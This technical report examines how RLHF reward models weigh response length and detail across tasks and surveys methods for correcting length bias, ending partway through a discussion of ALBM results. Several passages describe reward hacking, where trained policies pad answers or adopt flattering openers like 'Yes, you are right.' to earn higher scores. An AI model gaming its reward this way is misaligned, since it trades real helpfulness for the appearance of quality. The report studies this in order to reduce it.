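# How reward models score length, detail and hedging across kinds of task

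## How a reward model learns a score, and where the prompt enters it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use that number to train chat assistants in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes three steps: fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

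A reward model gives each answer a single score, which has to reflect everything people like or dislike about it, including its accuracy, length, level of detail and hedging (wording that marks a claim as uncertain). People's preferences about length, detail and hedging depend on the request. Four paragraphs suit a reader who wants to understand inflation but are too long for one who wants the date of an election. Length should therefore affect the score differently from one prompt to the next. The mathematics and the usual architecture allow this, but it is much less clear how far the reward models in use do it.

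### From comparisons to a trained policy

The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with the one a person preferred labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Its developers split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. When annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response, developers commonly discard that information and keep only which response was preferred.

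To get from wins and losses to scores, most developers start from the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for rating items from paired comparisons. Several separate lines of reasoning lead to the same rule, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect them. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that response y₁ beats response y₂ is then

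P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The inverse function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a win rate back into a lead.

Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

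−ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. With enough comparisons, and under the assumptions of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the estimated scores converge on the true ones up to an additive constant. Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss, but according to Lambert none has become standard. For example, the developers of Llama 2 added a margin that required a larger difference in score where annotators had a stronger preference, but the developers of Llama 3 removed it after seeing diminishing improvements.

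The policy is the language model that training adjusts. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. Without some check, the policy would drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that does best under this objective:

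π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) rescales the results for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, the scores influence the result much more than the reference probabilities do.

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. For length, a reward model needs the right size of weight as well as the right direction on a given prompt, because the size determines how hard training pushes toward longer or shorter responses.

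### Length, verbosity and elaboration

A response can be longer because it uses more words to say the same thing or because it gives more information. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. "About ten minutes" answers the question in three words. "When it comes to boiling an egg until the yolk is firm, the time that you will need is about ten minutes" uses 22 words to give the same answer. "About ten minutes in boiling water, then five in cold water, which stops the cooking and makes the shell easier to peel" is also 22 words long, but it adds a second step and the reasons for it.

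Length here is the number of words, though it is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Extra words are elaboration if they add information and verbosity if they don't. A term in the score that depends only on length gives the two 22-word answers the same credit.

Researchers mostly work with length because it is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) document how closely reward scores follow length, but they grant that optimising for length may be legitimate, since longer outputs may be more informative. The same tension appears in a judging prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation in which a language model compares two answers. The prompt lists depth and level of detail as factors to consider, and a few lines later it adds: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."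 To follow both instructions, the judge has to distinguish useful detail from wordiness.

Even if a reward model can tell elaboration from padding, it still has to use the prompt to judge how much elaboration is right. Padding is unwelcome on nearly every prompt, but the right amount of elaboration depends on the request. For example, someone at the stove who asks for a cooking time wants the number of minutes, and advice about cold water gets in the way, even if it is sound.

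### What the prompt can change

Suppose a reward model adds a bonus f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, say 2 points for anything in answer to a factual question. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both receive the bonus:

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding a bonus f(x) that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted win rate nor the loss. It also leaves the trained policy unchanged, because it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt, and the normalizer Z(x), by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β). Rafailov and colleagues state both results as lemmas, and they treat two reward functions as equivalent whenever the difference between them depends only on the prompt. The bonus does not affect best-of-N sampling either, which generates N responses to a single prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

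It therefore does a reward model no good to register that a prompt is a factual question and add this to a running total. The information has to change how much some property of the response counts. For length, the simplest way to write this is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · length(y)

Here q(x, y) is the quality of the response apart from its length, and w(x) is a prompt-conditioned weight, meaning that the reward model computes it from the prompt. If two responses to the same prompt have equal quality, their scores differ by w(x) times the difference in length, so the longer one scores higher when w(x) is positive and lower when it is negative. Statisticians call the product of w(x) and length an interaction. If a reward model gives length the same weight for every prompt, w(x) is a constant.

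The formula is a simplification, since it gives the thousandth token the same value as the tenth. It also leaves some freedom in how to divide the credit between its two terms, because useful elaboration makes an answer both longer and better.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) applies an explicit version of this formula to the length of a model's reasoning. Its reward is correctness (0 or 1) plus a length term, which is positive for questions where longer reasoning is more accurate, negative where shorter reasoning is more accurate, and zero where there is no difference. This works because the researchers can check the answers and measure accuracy at each length. No such measurement is readily available for human preferences, so the reward model has to learn w(x) from the pairs.

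A standard reward model can score length differently depending on the prompt, though whether its data and training lead it to do so is an open question. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the network takes in the prompt and response together, and a linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score. On its own, the linear layer can only add components of that state. If one component stood for "factual question" and another for "long response", the layer would sum the two, and the prompt's contribution would cancel when comparing responses to the same prompt. But the earlier layers combine prompt and response in non-linear ways, so they can form something like the product of the two components before the linear layer receives it.

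### A worked example

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, expect people to prefer longer, more detailed answers to "Explain to me like I'm five" but short, direct answers to "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" The garlic question is arguably a request for an explanation too, so the boundary between types of task is not sharp. An invented dataset with a sharp boundary makes it easier to see why the difference between tasks matters.

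Let half the prompts ask for an explanation and half for a fact. In every pair one response is 100 tokens longer than the other, and length is the only cue available. On the explanation prompts the longer response wins 80% of comparisons. On the factual prompts it wins 40%. The Bradley–Terry rule converts these rates into the correct weights, or slopes, per 100 tokens:

- explanations: logit(0.8) = 1.39
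- facts: logit(0.4) = −0.41

If a reward model has one slope for all prompts, the slope that minimises the loss is logit(0.6) = 0.41, because the longer response wins 60% of the time over the whole dataset. This is a little below the average of the two correct slopes, 0.49, because the fit matches the overall win rate rather than the slopes. The learned slope is too small for explanations, and for factual prompts it has the right size but the wrong sign.

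| Use of length | Accuracy on explanations | Accuracy on facts | Overall accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| One slope for all prompts | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.673 |
| One slope per task type | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.587 |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would keep the single slope, since it beats ignoring length by ten points. But the harm is all on the factual prompts, where the model does worse than chance. Ignoring length fixes that, but then the model can't use length to score explanations either. Moving from no slope to one slope lowers the training loss (last column) by 0.020, while separate slopes lower it by 0.106, about five times as much. So the standard loss does favor a model that learns the interaction, at least in a dataset as clean as this one.

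The single slope also depends on the mix of prompts. If explanations made up a quarter of the dataset instead of half, the longer response would win exactly 50% of comparisons overall and the slope would be zero. Length and preference would be uncorrelated across that dataset, although length matters on every prompt. With still fewer explanations, the slope would turn negative, and its sign would be wrong for the explanation prompts instead of the others.

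Policy training magnifies the error. Suppose two factual answers are equally good and equally probable under the reference model, but one is 100 tokens longer. With β at 0.1 and the correct slope, the optimal policy produces the shorter answer about 58 times as often as the longer one. The single slope reverses that ratio. A real training run may stop well short of its optimum, but Singhal and colleagues use a β of 0.04, which would make the optimal policy's preference even stronger.

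Pooled figures from real datasets are close to the invented 60%. Singhal and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open questions. The figure was 59.6% in Stack, which takes its preferences from upvotes on technical questions, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. We can't tell from these totals whether the preference for length is mild on every prompt, or strong on some prompts and reversed on others.

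*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyzes a more general version of the problem, in which preferences depend on context that the model does not receive. Preference learning then averages over the contexts by a rule equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that ranks options by how they fare on average against the alternatives. In the paper's example, the result gave too little weight to a minority of low-income students who cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants. A single slope for length similarly averages over task types, but here the reward model has the information it needs to do better, because its input includes the prompt, which shows the task type.

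### Whether training produces the interaction

A reward model can learn a separate slope for length on each kind of prompt only if its dataset contains enough pairs of unequal length for each kind, and if training doesn't stop at a simpler pattern that fits most of the pairs. Two experiments give a first idea of how much reward models use the prompt.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the input of reward models for mathematics and left only the solution. The scores generally changed less than when they deleted parts of the solution. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, and average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% with no selection. Pairing a solution with the wrong question, or altering the numbers in the question, changed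 the scores more than deleting the question did, so these models do respond to a prompt that clashes with the response. However, they were trained on labels of correctness rather than preference pairs, and a written solution tends to repeat much of the problem. The result therefore gives reason to suspect, but does not show, that preference-trained models would also score responses much the same without the prompt.

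Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, ran a closer test, holding the responses fixed and varying the prompt. For each task they had language models write four responses that differed along five dimensions of style, including conciseness. They then had a model write four prompts, each making a different response the right choice. When the task was to define armed robbery, a terse, formal response matched a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one matched a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

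A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the same response first all four times, and would be right on 25% of prompts and in 50% of pairwise comparisons. The best results among 24 reward models were 49.27% of prompts and 69.97% of comparisons. The better models therefore do adjust their scores to the prompt, but even they rank the wrong response first about half the time. Other things varied besides length, so these figures do not isolate its effect. The prompts were also explicit about the kind of answer they called for, and a bare factual question gives a reward model less information about that.

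Researchers have proposed three ways to handle the influence of length on reward scores. The first is to remove it on every prompt, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) tries to do with a probe that corrects the scores. Bu and colleagues argue instead for keeping length in the score and learning its weight from the prompt, with separate outputs for quality and length. The third is to replace the single holistic judgement with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the given prompt. Lambert's textbook now has a section on this practice.

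## The case for removing the influence of length

Length is one of the easiest properties of a response for a reward model to detect and for a policy to change. A network can estimate a text's length without understanding it, and adding a paragraph is much easier than correcting an error. Those who want to remove length from the score argue that any credit for it will draw the policy towards longer answers, whether or not they are better. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes such rewards as spurious because they follow patterns that are easy to identify but do not represent the quality of the response. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high scores this way without doing what its developers intended, and Chen and colleagues consider verbosity its most common form in practice.

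*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which two responses explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One explains in two sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is longer, puts phrases in bold, and attributes the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 compared with −3.05 for the true one.

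Human raters often prefer longer answers too. Supporters of this position mostly treat this preference as a flaw in the labels that a reward model shouldn't learn. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a causal diagram in which length affects the preference label separately from the true reward. They argue that collecting more comparisons doesn't help because the new labels contain the same tendency. They conclude that a reward model should give a response the same score it would have received at any other length, a property statisticians call counterfactual invariance.

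### The early evidence

Singhal and colleagues studied how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer outputs. They trained a reward model and a policy, both based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, on each of three datasets: WebGPT (19,600 comparisons), Stack (100,000) and RLCD (40,000). Policy training lengthened the average output from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

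One test separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting outputs from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward within each bucket. On WebGPT, answers of a given length earned hardly more reward after training than before, which suggests that training did little to improve the answers in ways other than length.

They then trained policies without any learned reward model. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an output's length equals the target L, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a control, they also sampled eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest. AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators run on OpenAI's language models, compared the results with the starting model's outputs.

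| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in reward from training | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight outputs | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT may be unreliable, because few outputs from before and after training fell into the same length buckets. In a repeat run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, the share rose to 15.1%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so training had less room to lengthen them.

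Judged by win rate, a formula that ignores both the prompt and the content did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this could explain only part of the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons with outputs averaging 118 tokens, while the longest-of-eight outputs averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target length by becoming more descriptive. If so, rewarding length alone produced some useful elaboration as well as extra words.

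The reward models also favoured length far more than their training data did. The researchers sampled eight outputs for each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, although WebGPT's raters had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the WebGPT average means that length and score moved in opposite directions on at most 28% of its prompts, though these were all open questions that invite long answers.

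To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. In most pairs, it barely favoured either response. Where it became confident, it usually favoured the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. This supports the claim that length is easy to learn. A small group of easy pairs seems to have turned a mild preference for longer responses in the labels into a strong one in the scores.

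Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported the same pattern on other data in *Loose lips sink ships*. They used a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers to score 4,000 outputs, and found a strong correlation between score and length.

### Changing the training data

Singhal and colleagues first tried to restrain the policy without changing the reward model. They strengthened the KL penalty, subtracted points for length, rescaled the rewards and excluded long outputs from training. Some of these runs failed to learn, and the rest still produced longer outputs than the starting model. The researchers concluded that the main problem was the reward model.

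One remedy is to balance the reward model's training data. One study grouped pairs of responses by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at every step. For example, if the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in 60 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 40, it would drop 20 of the 60. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, though accuracy also fell. On RLCD, the correlation only fell to 0.62. A policy trained with the balanced Stack model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. The equivalent policy on RLCD won only 44%.

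Balancing applies the same rule to every prompt. In the worked example of the previous section, the longer response won 60% of comparisons overall, so a developer would balance the dataset by discarding a third of the pairs in which it won. The longer response's win rate would fall from 80% to about 73% on explanations and from 40% to about 31% on facts. The slope would fall by 0.41 for both, from 1.39 to 0.98 for explanations and from −0.41 to −0.81 for facts.

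A reward model that uses the prompt could still learn from the balanced data that explanations should be longer than factual answers. But it would reward length too little on explanations and penalise it twice as heavily as it should on factual answers. Balancing lowers every slope by the same amount until the average effect of length is zero, and that average depends on the mix of prompts. A developer who balanced each task type separately would set both slopes to zero.

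Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, change the data more selectively. In natural pairs, the longer response usually also differs in content, so they edit responses to vary one property at a time. Some edits change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others change the information but keep the length, for example by removing or replacing a detail. They count two responses as equally long if both fall in the same one of five length bands, and use a classifier to check that length edits preserve the meaning.

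Suppose the reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. Kim and colleagues make several versions of A at B's length and several versions of B at A's length. If the ranking reverses in more than half of the resulting comparisons, they attribute the original preference to length bias. They then add a corrected pair to the training data, in which B beats the shortened version of A. They also add pairs in which a response beats an equally long version of itself with worse content. In their evaluations, the retrained model shows less length bias and leads to more concise outputs. But the corrected label comes from the reward model's own reversed ranking, not a new human judgement, so the reward model's other mistakes can pass into the new data.

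Kim and colleagues' method comes close to separating verbosity from elaboration. In the egg example, it would remove the credit for padding and leave the reward model to score the extra step about cold water.

Because each pair is tested separately, the correction can be larger for some prompts than for others, even though the test for bias is the same for all of them. A uniform test is easier to defend for padding than for length as a whole, but the edited pairs give the reward model little information about how much elaboration a prompt calls for.

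### Changing how the reward model trains

Other researchers keep the original pairs and change the training procedure. Shen and colleagues trained two networks together and multiplied their outputs to predict each preference. The main network had 7 billion parameters and the other had 560 million. The researchers added random noise to the smaller network's input, which disrupted the meaning but left the length intact. The small network was supposed to account for the effect of length so that the main one would not learn it, and the researchers discarded it after training. Its correction could vary with the prompt only to the extent that it still received information about the prompt, which the noise was meant to destroy.

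ODIN uses a single network with two outputs, or heads. Both are linear layers that read the same internal state. One produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The network adds the two scores and fits the sum, r_Q + r_L, to the recorded preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
2. A penalty, |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), pushes length out of the quality score and into the length score. Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, over all the responses in a training batch.
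3. A further penalty keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different parts of the internal state.
4. Once training ends, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

Chen and colleagues trained this model on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between the quality score and length fell to −0.03, and accuracy dropped by less than one point. They also compared policies at matching lengths, so that none could win just because its answers were longer. Eight college students preferred the policies trained with ODIN to those trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty, so the benefit went beyond shorter answers.

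A quality score can have a correlation with length close to zero and still favor the longer of two answers. When people had preferred the longer response, the standard model ranked the pair correctly 86.8% of the time and ODIN 82.4%. When they had preferred the shorter one, the figures were 39.3% and 45.4%. People preferred the longer response in 66% of test pairs, so these accuracies imply that the standard model chose it in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, both more often than people did.

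This may be partly because the penalty pools responses to many prompts. The network can lower a correlation measured across prompts by giving lower scores to every response on prompts that attract long answers, without changing how it ranks the responses to each prompt.

For the same reason, the penalty does not require a slope of zero on each prompt. The quality head could favour length on explanations and penalise it on factual questions, as long as the effects cancelled out over the batch. The penalty would also allow the reverse, because it does not depend on the type of prompt. Only the preference data would favour one pattern over the other.

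Wang and colleagues impose a stricter condition, which they call causal regularisation. Testing counterfactual invariance directly would require the same response at two lengths, and they consider it very hard to turn a 100-token response into an equivalent one of 50 tokens. They therefore require the reward model's scores to be statistically independent of length, a condition that any invariant model must satisfy. They sort responses into bins by length and measure the distance between the score distributions of every pair of bins, using maximum mean discrepancy. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of these distances.

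The unconditional version compares all responses in one length bin with all those in another. The conditional version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected, so "conditional" refers to the preference label, not the prompt. This version is easier to reconcile with a real advantage for longer answers. If people choose longer answers more often, those answers can have a higher average score even though chosen responses of different lengths score alike.

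The conditional version reduced flattery much more than the unconditional one in a test by Wang and colleagues. They built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected response the other 20%. They sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 93% of prompts. That share was 63% with the unconditional version and 20% with the conditional one.

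Both versions reportedly gave a better trade-off between win rate and length than a standard reward model with a length penalty. Stronger regularisation also moved shorter responses up the ranking. The method may have removed a bias or overcorrected for it, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. Both versions pool all prompts, so neither can adjust its correction to the task.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that many corrections assume a straight-line relation between length and score. Their method, FiMi-RM, measures the shape of the relation. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias. They then train a small second network, which receives only the length of each response, to output a value that correlates as closely as possible with the reward model's score. Finally, they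 continue training the reward model with a penalty for any correlation with that value, switching between the two networks every eight steps to keep the fitted curve up to date.

The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed deduction per token would therefore remove too little credit from short responses or too much from long ones. Zhao and colleagues compared their correction with others on Anthropic's data, using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They report accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer response (58% of the test set) and pairs in which people preferred the shorter one. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the approximate share of all pairs in which each reward model chose the longer response.

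| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Chose the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen, *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma, *ODIN* | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

On Qwen, FiMi-RM chose the longer response about as often as people did, and on Gemma slightly less often. Policies trained on its choices also wrote shorter answers. With Qwen, the average length fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. But a reward model can choose the longer response at the right overall rate and still choose it on the wrong prompts. FiMi-RM's fitting network never receives the prompt, so it produces the same curve for every kind of task.

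### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, and many developers use reward models that others have built. The simplest correction for a finished model is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character or token. Reward models use different scales, so a penalty that suits one can be far too small or too large for another.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use the scores themselves to estimate the deduction for length. They collect a large set of scored responses. For each length, they fit a line through the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. They join these fits into a smooth curve of score against length, then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score. The procedure needs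 no new labels or training, and a single processor can calibrate 300,000 responses in 30 seconds. It also works on reward models that favour shorter responses.

Huang and colleagues tested the calibration on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. It raised the average score of 33 reward models by 2.93 points on its own and by 3.11 points when combined with a length penalty, though a few models got slightly worse. They also used calibrated scores to select training pairs for two chat models. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and a statistical adjustment removes its preference for length, the chat models' win rates rose by about 7 to 10 points.

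Part of the gain on RewardBench comes from the test set itself, where always picking the shorter response gives 60% accuracy, and 90% on the subset called Chat Hard. Any correction that moves scores towards shorter answers therefore has an advantage. Accuracy was highest when the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the fitted curve, which more than cancels the influence of length and so favours shorter answers.

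Shinoda and colleagues later ran the same calibration on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score the better response higher despite differences in style. The better response is the more elaborately styled one in the Easy split and the less elaborately styled one in the Hard split. Calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy on the Hard split from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the Easy split from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the calibration mostly replaced one set of errors with another.

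The method assumes that, for any two lengths, differences in true quality average out to zero. Huang and colleagues consider this reasonable for a general set of prompts but acknowledge that it can fail for a subset, such as prompts that all ask for concise answers. They offer a constant that strengthens or weakens the correction for a given application.

Within an application, though, the calibration subtracts the same curve on every prompt. If the curve is a straight line with slope c, the weight on length in the earlier formula changes from w(x) to w(x) − c. Any differences in this weight between prompts that the reward model has learned therefore remain, whether or not they are correct. A developer could sort prompts by task and fit a separate curve for each task, but this would only bring the average effect of length to zero within each task.

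Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler intervention inside the network. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length or with one of four other features: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. When the reward model scores a new response, they fix those neurons at their median values, so the neurons no longer carry information about the feature. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons, most of them in the early layers.

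The intervention largely avoids the trade-off on RM-Bench, but it corrects much less than calibration does. FsfairX's accuracy rose by half a point to 89.0% on the Easy split and fell slightly to 49.0% on the Hard split. When the researchers used the edited model to train a Llama chat model, the average answer shortened from 2,368 characters to 2,345, compared with 1,929 after calibration. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5% with the intervention and to 43.1% with calibration. The unadjusted win rate rose from 49.7% to 51.2% with the intervention but fell to 47.1% with calibration.

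The medians are the same for every prompt. Their effect on the score can still vary, because later layers combine them with everything else in the network, but nothing in the method makes that variation match what the task requires. The method could also damage a reward model's learned ability to treat length differently by task. If later layers combine a neuron's information about length with the type of task, fixing that neuron's value removes the interaction along with the bias.

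### Whether zero is the right target

Nearly all of these methods aim to reduce the average effect of length to zero, and some of their own developers doubt that this goal is correct. Zhao and colleagues write in their limitations section that it remains an open question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length. They note that people often rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague answers, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail. In such cases a longer response may be better partly because of the content it adds, and a score that is independent of length could miss this.

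The best reply is that a known neutral rule is safer than a learned exception. If length has zero weight, the score doesn't push the policy toward longer or shorter answers, and the KL penalty keeps them near the reference model's usual lengths. A mistaken exception pushes answers away from those lengths. A reward model would also have to learn its exceptions from the same human labels that caused the general bias, and it may have few examples for some kinds of prompt. Neutrality is easier to check, too. A developer can pad a response and see whether its score changes, but to check a learned weight, they would need to know how much length people want on that prompt.

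The strength of this reply depends on how accurately a reward model can learn the weights. For a given prompt, a learned weight improves on zero only if its error is smaller in size than the true weight. In the worked example the true slope for facts was −0.41, so any learned slope between −0.82 and zero would do better than ignoring length. On a prompt where length hardly matters, almost any learned weight would do worse. Under neutrality, a policy that can't gain from length may exploit another bias instead. The reply also assumes that the weight is zero on each prompt, but balancing, calibration and the correlation penalties only bring it to zero on average.

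## The case for learning the weight of length from the prompt

Uniform length corrections can make a reward model worse at predicting which answer people chose. Bu and colleagues found that balancing the training data lowered accuracy on WebGPT by about three points, and that ODIN lowered it by about four. They attribute the loss to treating length the same way on every query, which discards a preference that the raters really had.

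Bu and colleagues illustrate this by plotting reward scores against length on WebGPT. The standard reward model scores longer answers higher on every kind of query, while ODIN's scores barely change with length on any of them. They think the weight people give to length depends on the query, and neither model's scores follow that pattern.

Measuring how much people's preferences differ between tasks requires human data, and WebGPT isn't enough on its own because nearly all its prompts are open questions. Even if preferences do differ, a reward model must still be able to learn the right weight of length for each prompt from ordinary preference pairs. The experiments below try to establish that it can.

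### A reward model with a separate output for the prompt

Bu and colleagues call their method Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, or ALBM. One language model processes the text, and three small output layers, or heads, read its internal state:

- The quality head gives the response a score r_Q(x, y), which is meant to leave out the influence of length.
- The length head gives it a score r_L(x, y), which is meant to capture that influence.
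- The prompt analyser reads the prompt without the response and returns a weight, w(x).

The final score is

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

ALBM uses the formula from the start of the report, with a learned length score in place of a token count. Unlike ODIN, it keeps the length head for policy training and weights it according to the prompt. In the invented dataset of explanations and facts, if the length head gave one extra point for every 100 tokens, a prompt analyser that returned 1.39 on explanations and −0.41 on facts would reproduce the correct slopes. Scoring a response with ALBM takes only 0.75% longer than with a standard reward model.

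Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

1. The Bradley–Terry loss on the combined score r(x, y). No other term involves the prompt analyser, so w(x) comes entirely from the recorded preferences.
2. The same loss on r_Q alone and on r_L alone, so that each head has to predict the preferences by itself. ODIN fits only the sum of its two heads.
3. ODIN's correlation penalty, which pushes length out of the quality score and into the length score.
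4. ODIN's penalty for keeping the weights of those two heads at right angles.

These terms don't guarantee that each head learns only what its name suggests. The quality and length heads both take the prompt and response as input, and the correlation penalty covers a whole batch of prompts, so either head could learn some of the interaction between prompt and length, leaving less for w(x) to capture. The most direct check would be to list w(x) for a range of prompts and see whether it is higher for a request to explain something to a five-year-old than for the question about garlic. Bu and colleagues don't report these weights.

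The formula allows w(x) to be either zero or negative, and it is also somewhat unclear which it should be for a narrow question. The paper describes such queries as "length-neutral", which suggests a weight of zero, but it also predicts that users will prefer short, direct answers to them, which calls for a negative weight.

### Results on WebGPT

The main experiment used WebGPT and reward models built on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Bu and colleagues report overall accuracy, the rank correlation between score and length, and the failure rate on two subsets of the data, length-sensitive and length-neutral. Their appendix defines a pair as length-neutral if people chose the shorter response and as length-sensitive otherwise. The table below names the subsets by that definition and adds a last column calculated from the two failure rates.

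| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, longer chosen | Failures, shorter chosen | Average of the two failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 41.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 42.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 38.5% |

Bu and colleagues read the failure rates as evidence that ALBM distinguishes the two kinds of query. But the subsets are defined by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response, without reference to the prompt, and a prompt with several pairs could fall into both. Whatever the prompts are, a reward model that often picks the longer response will fail rarely where people chose the longer one and often where they chose the shorter one. Much of the pattern in these two columns therefore reflects how often each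 reward model picks the longer response.

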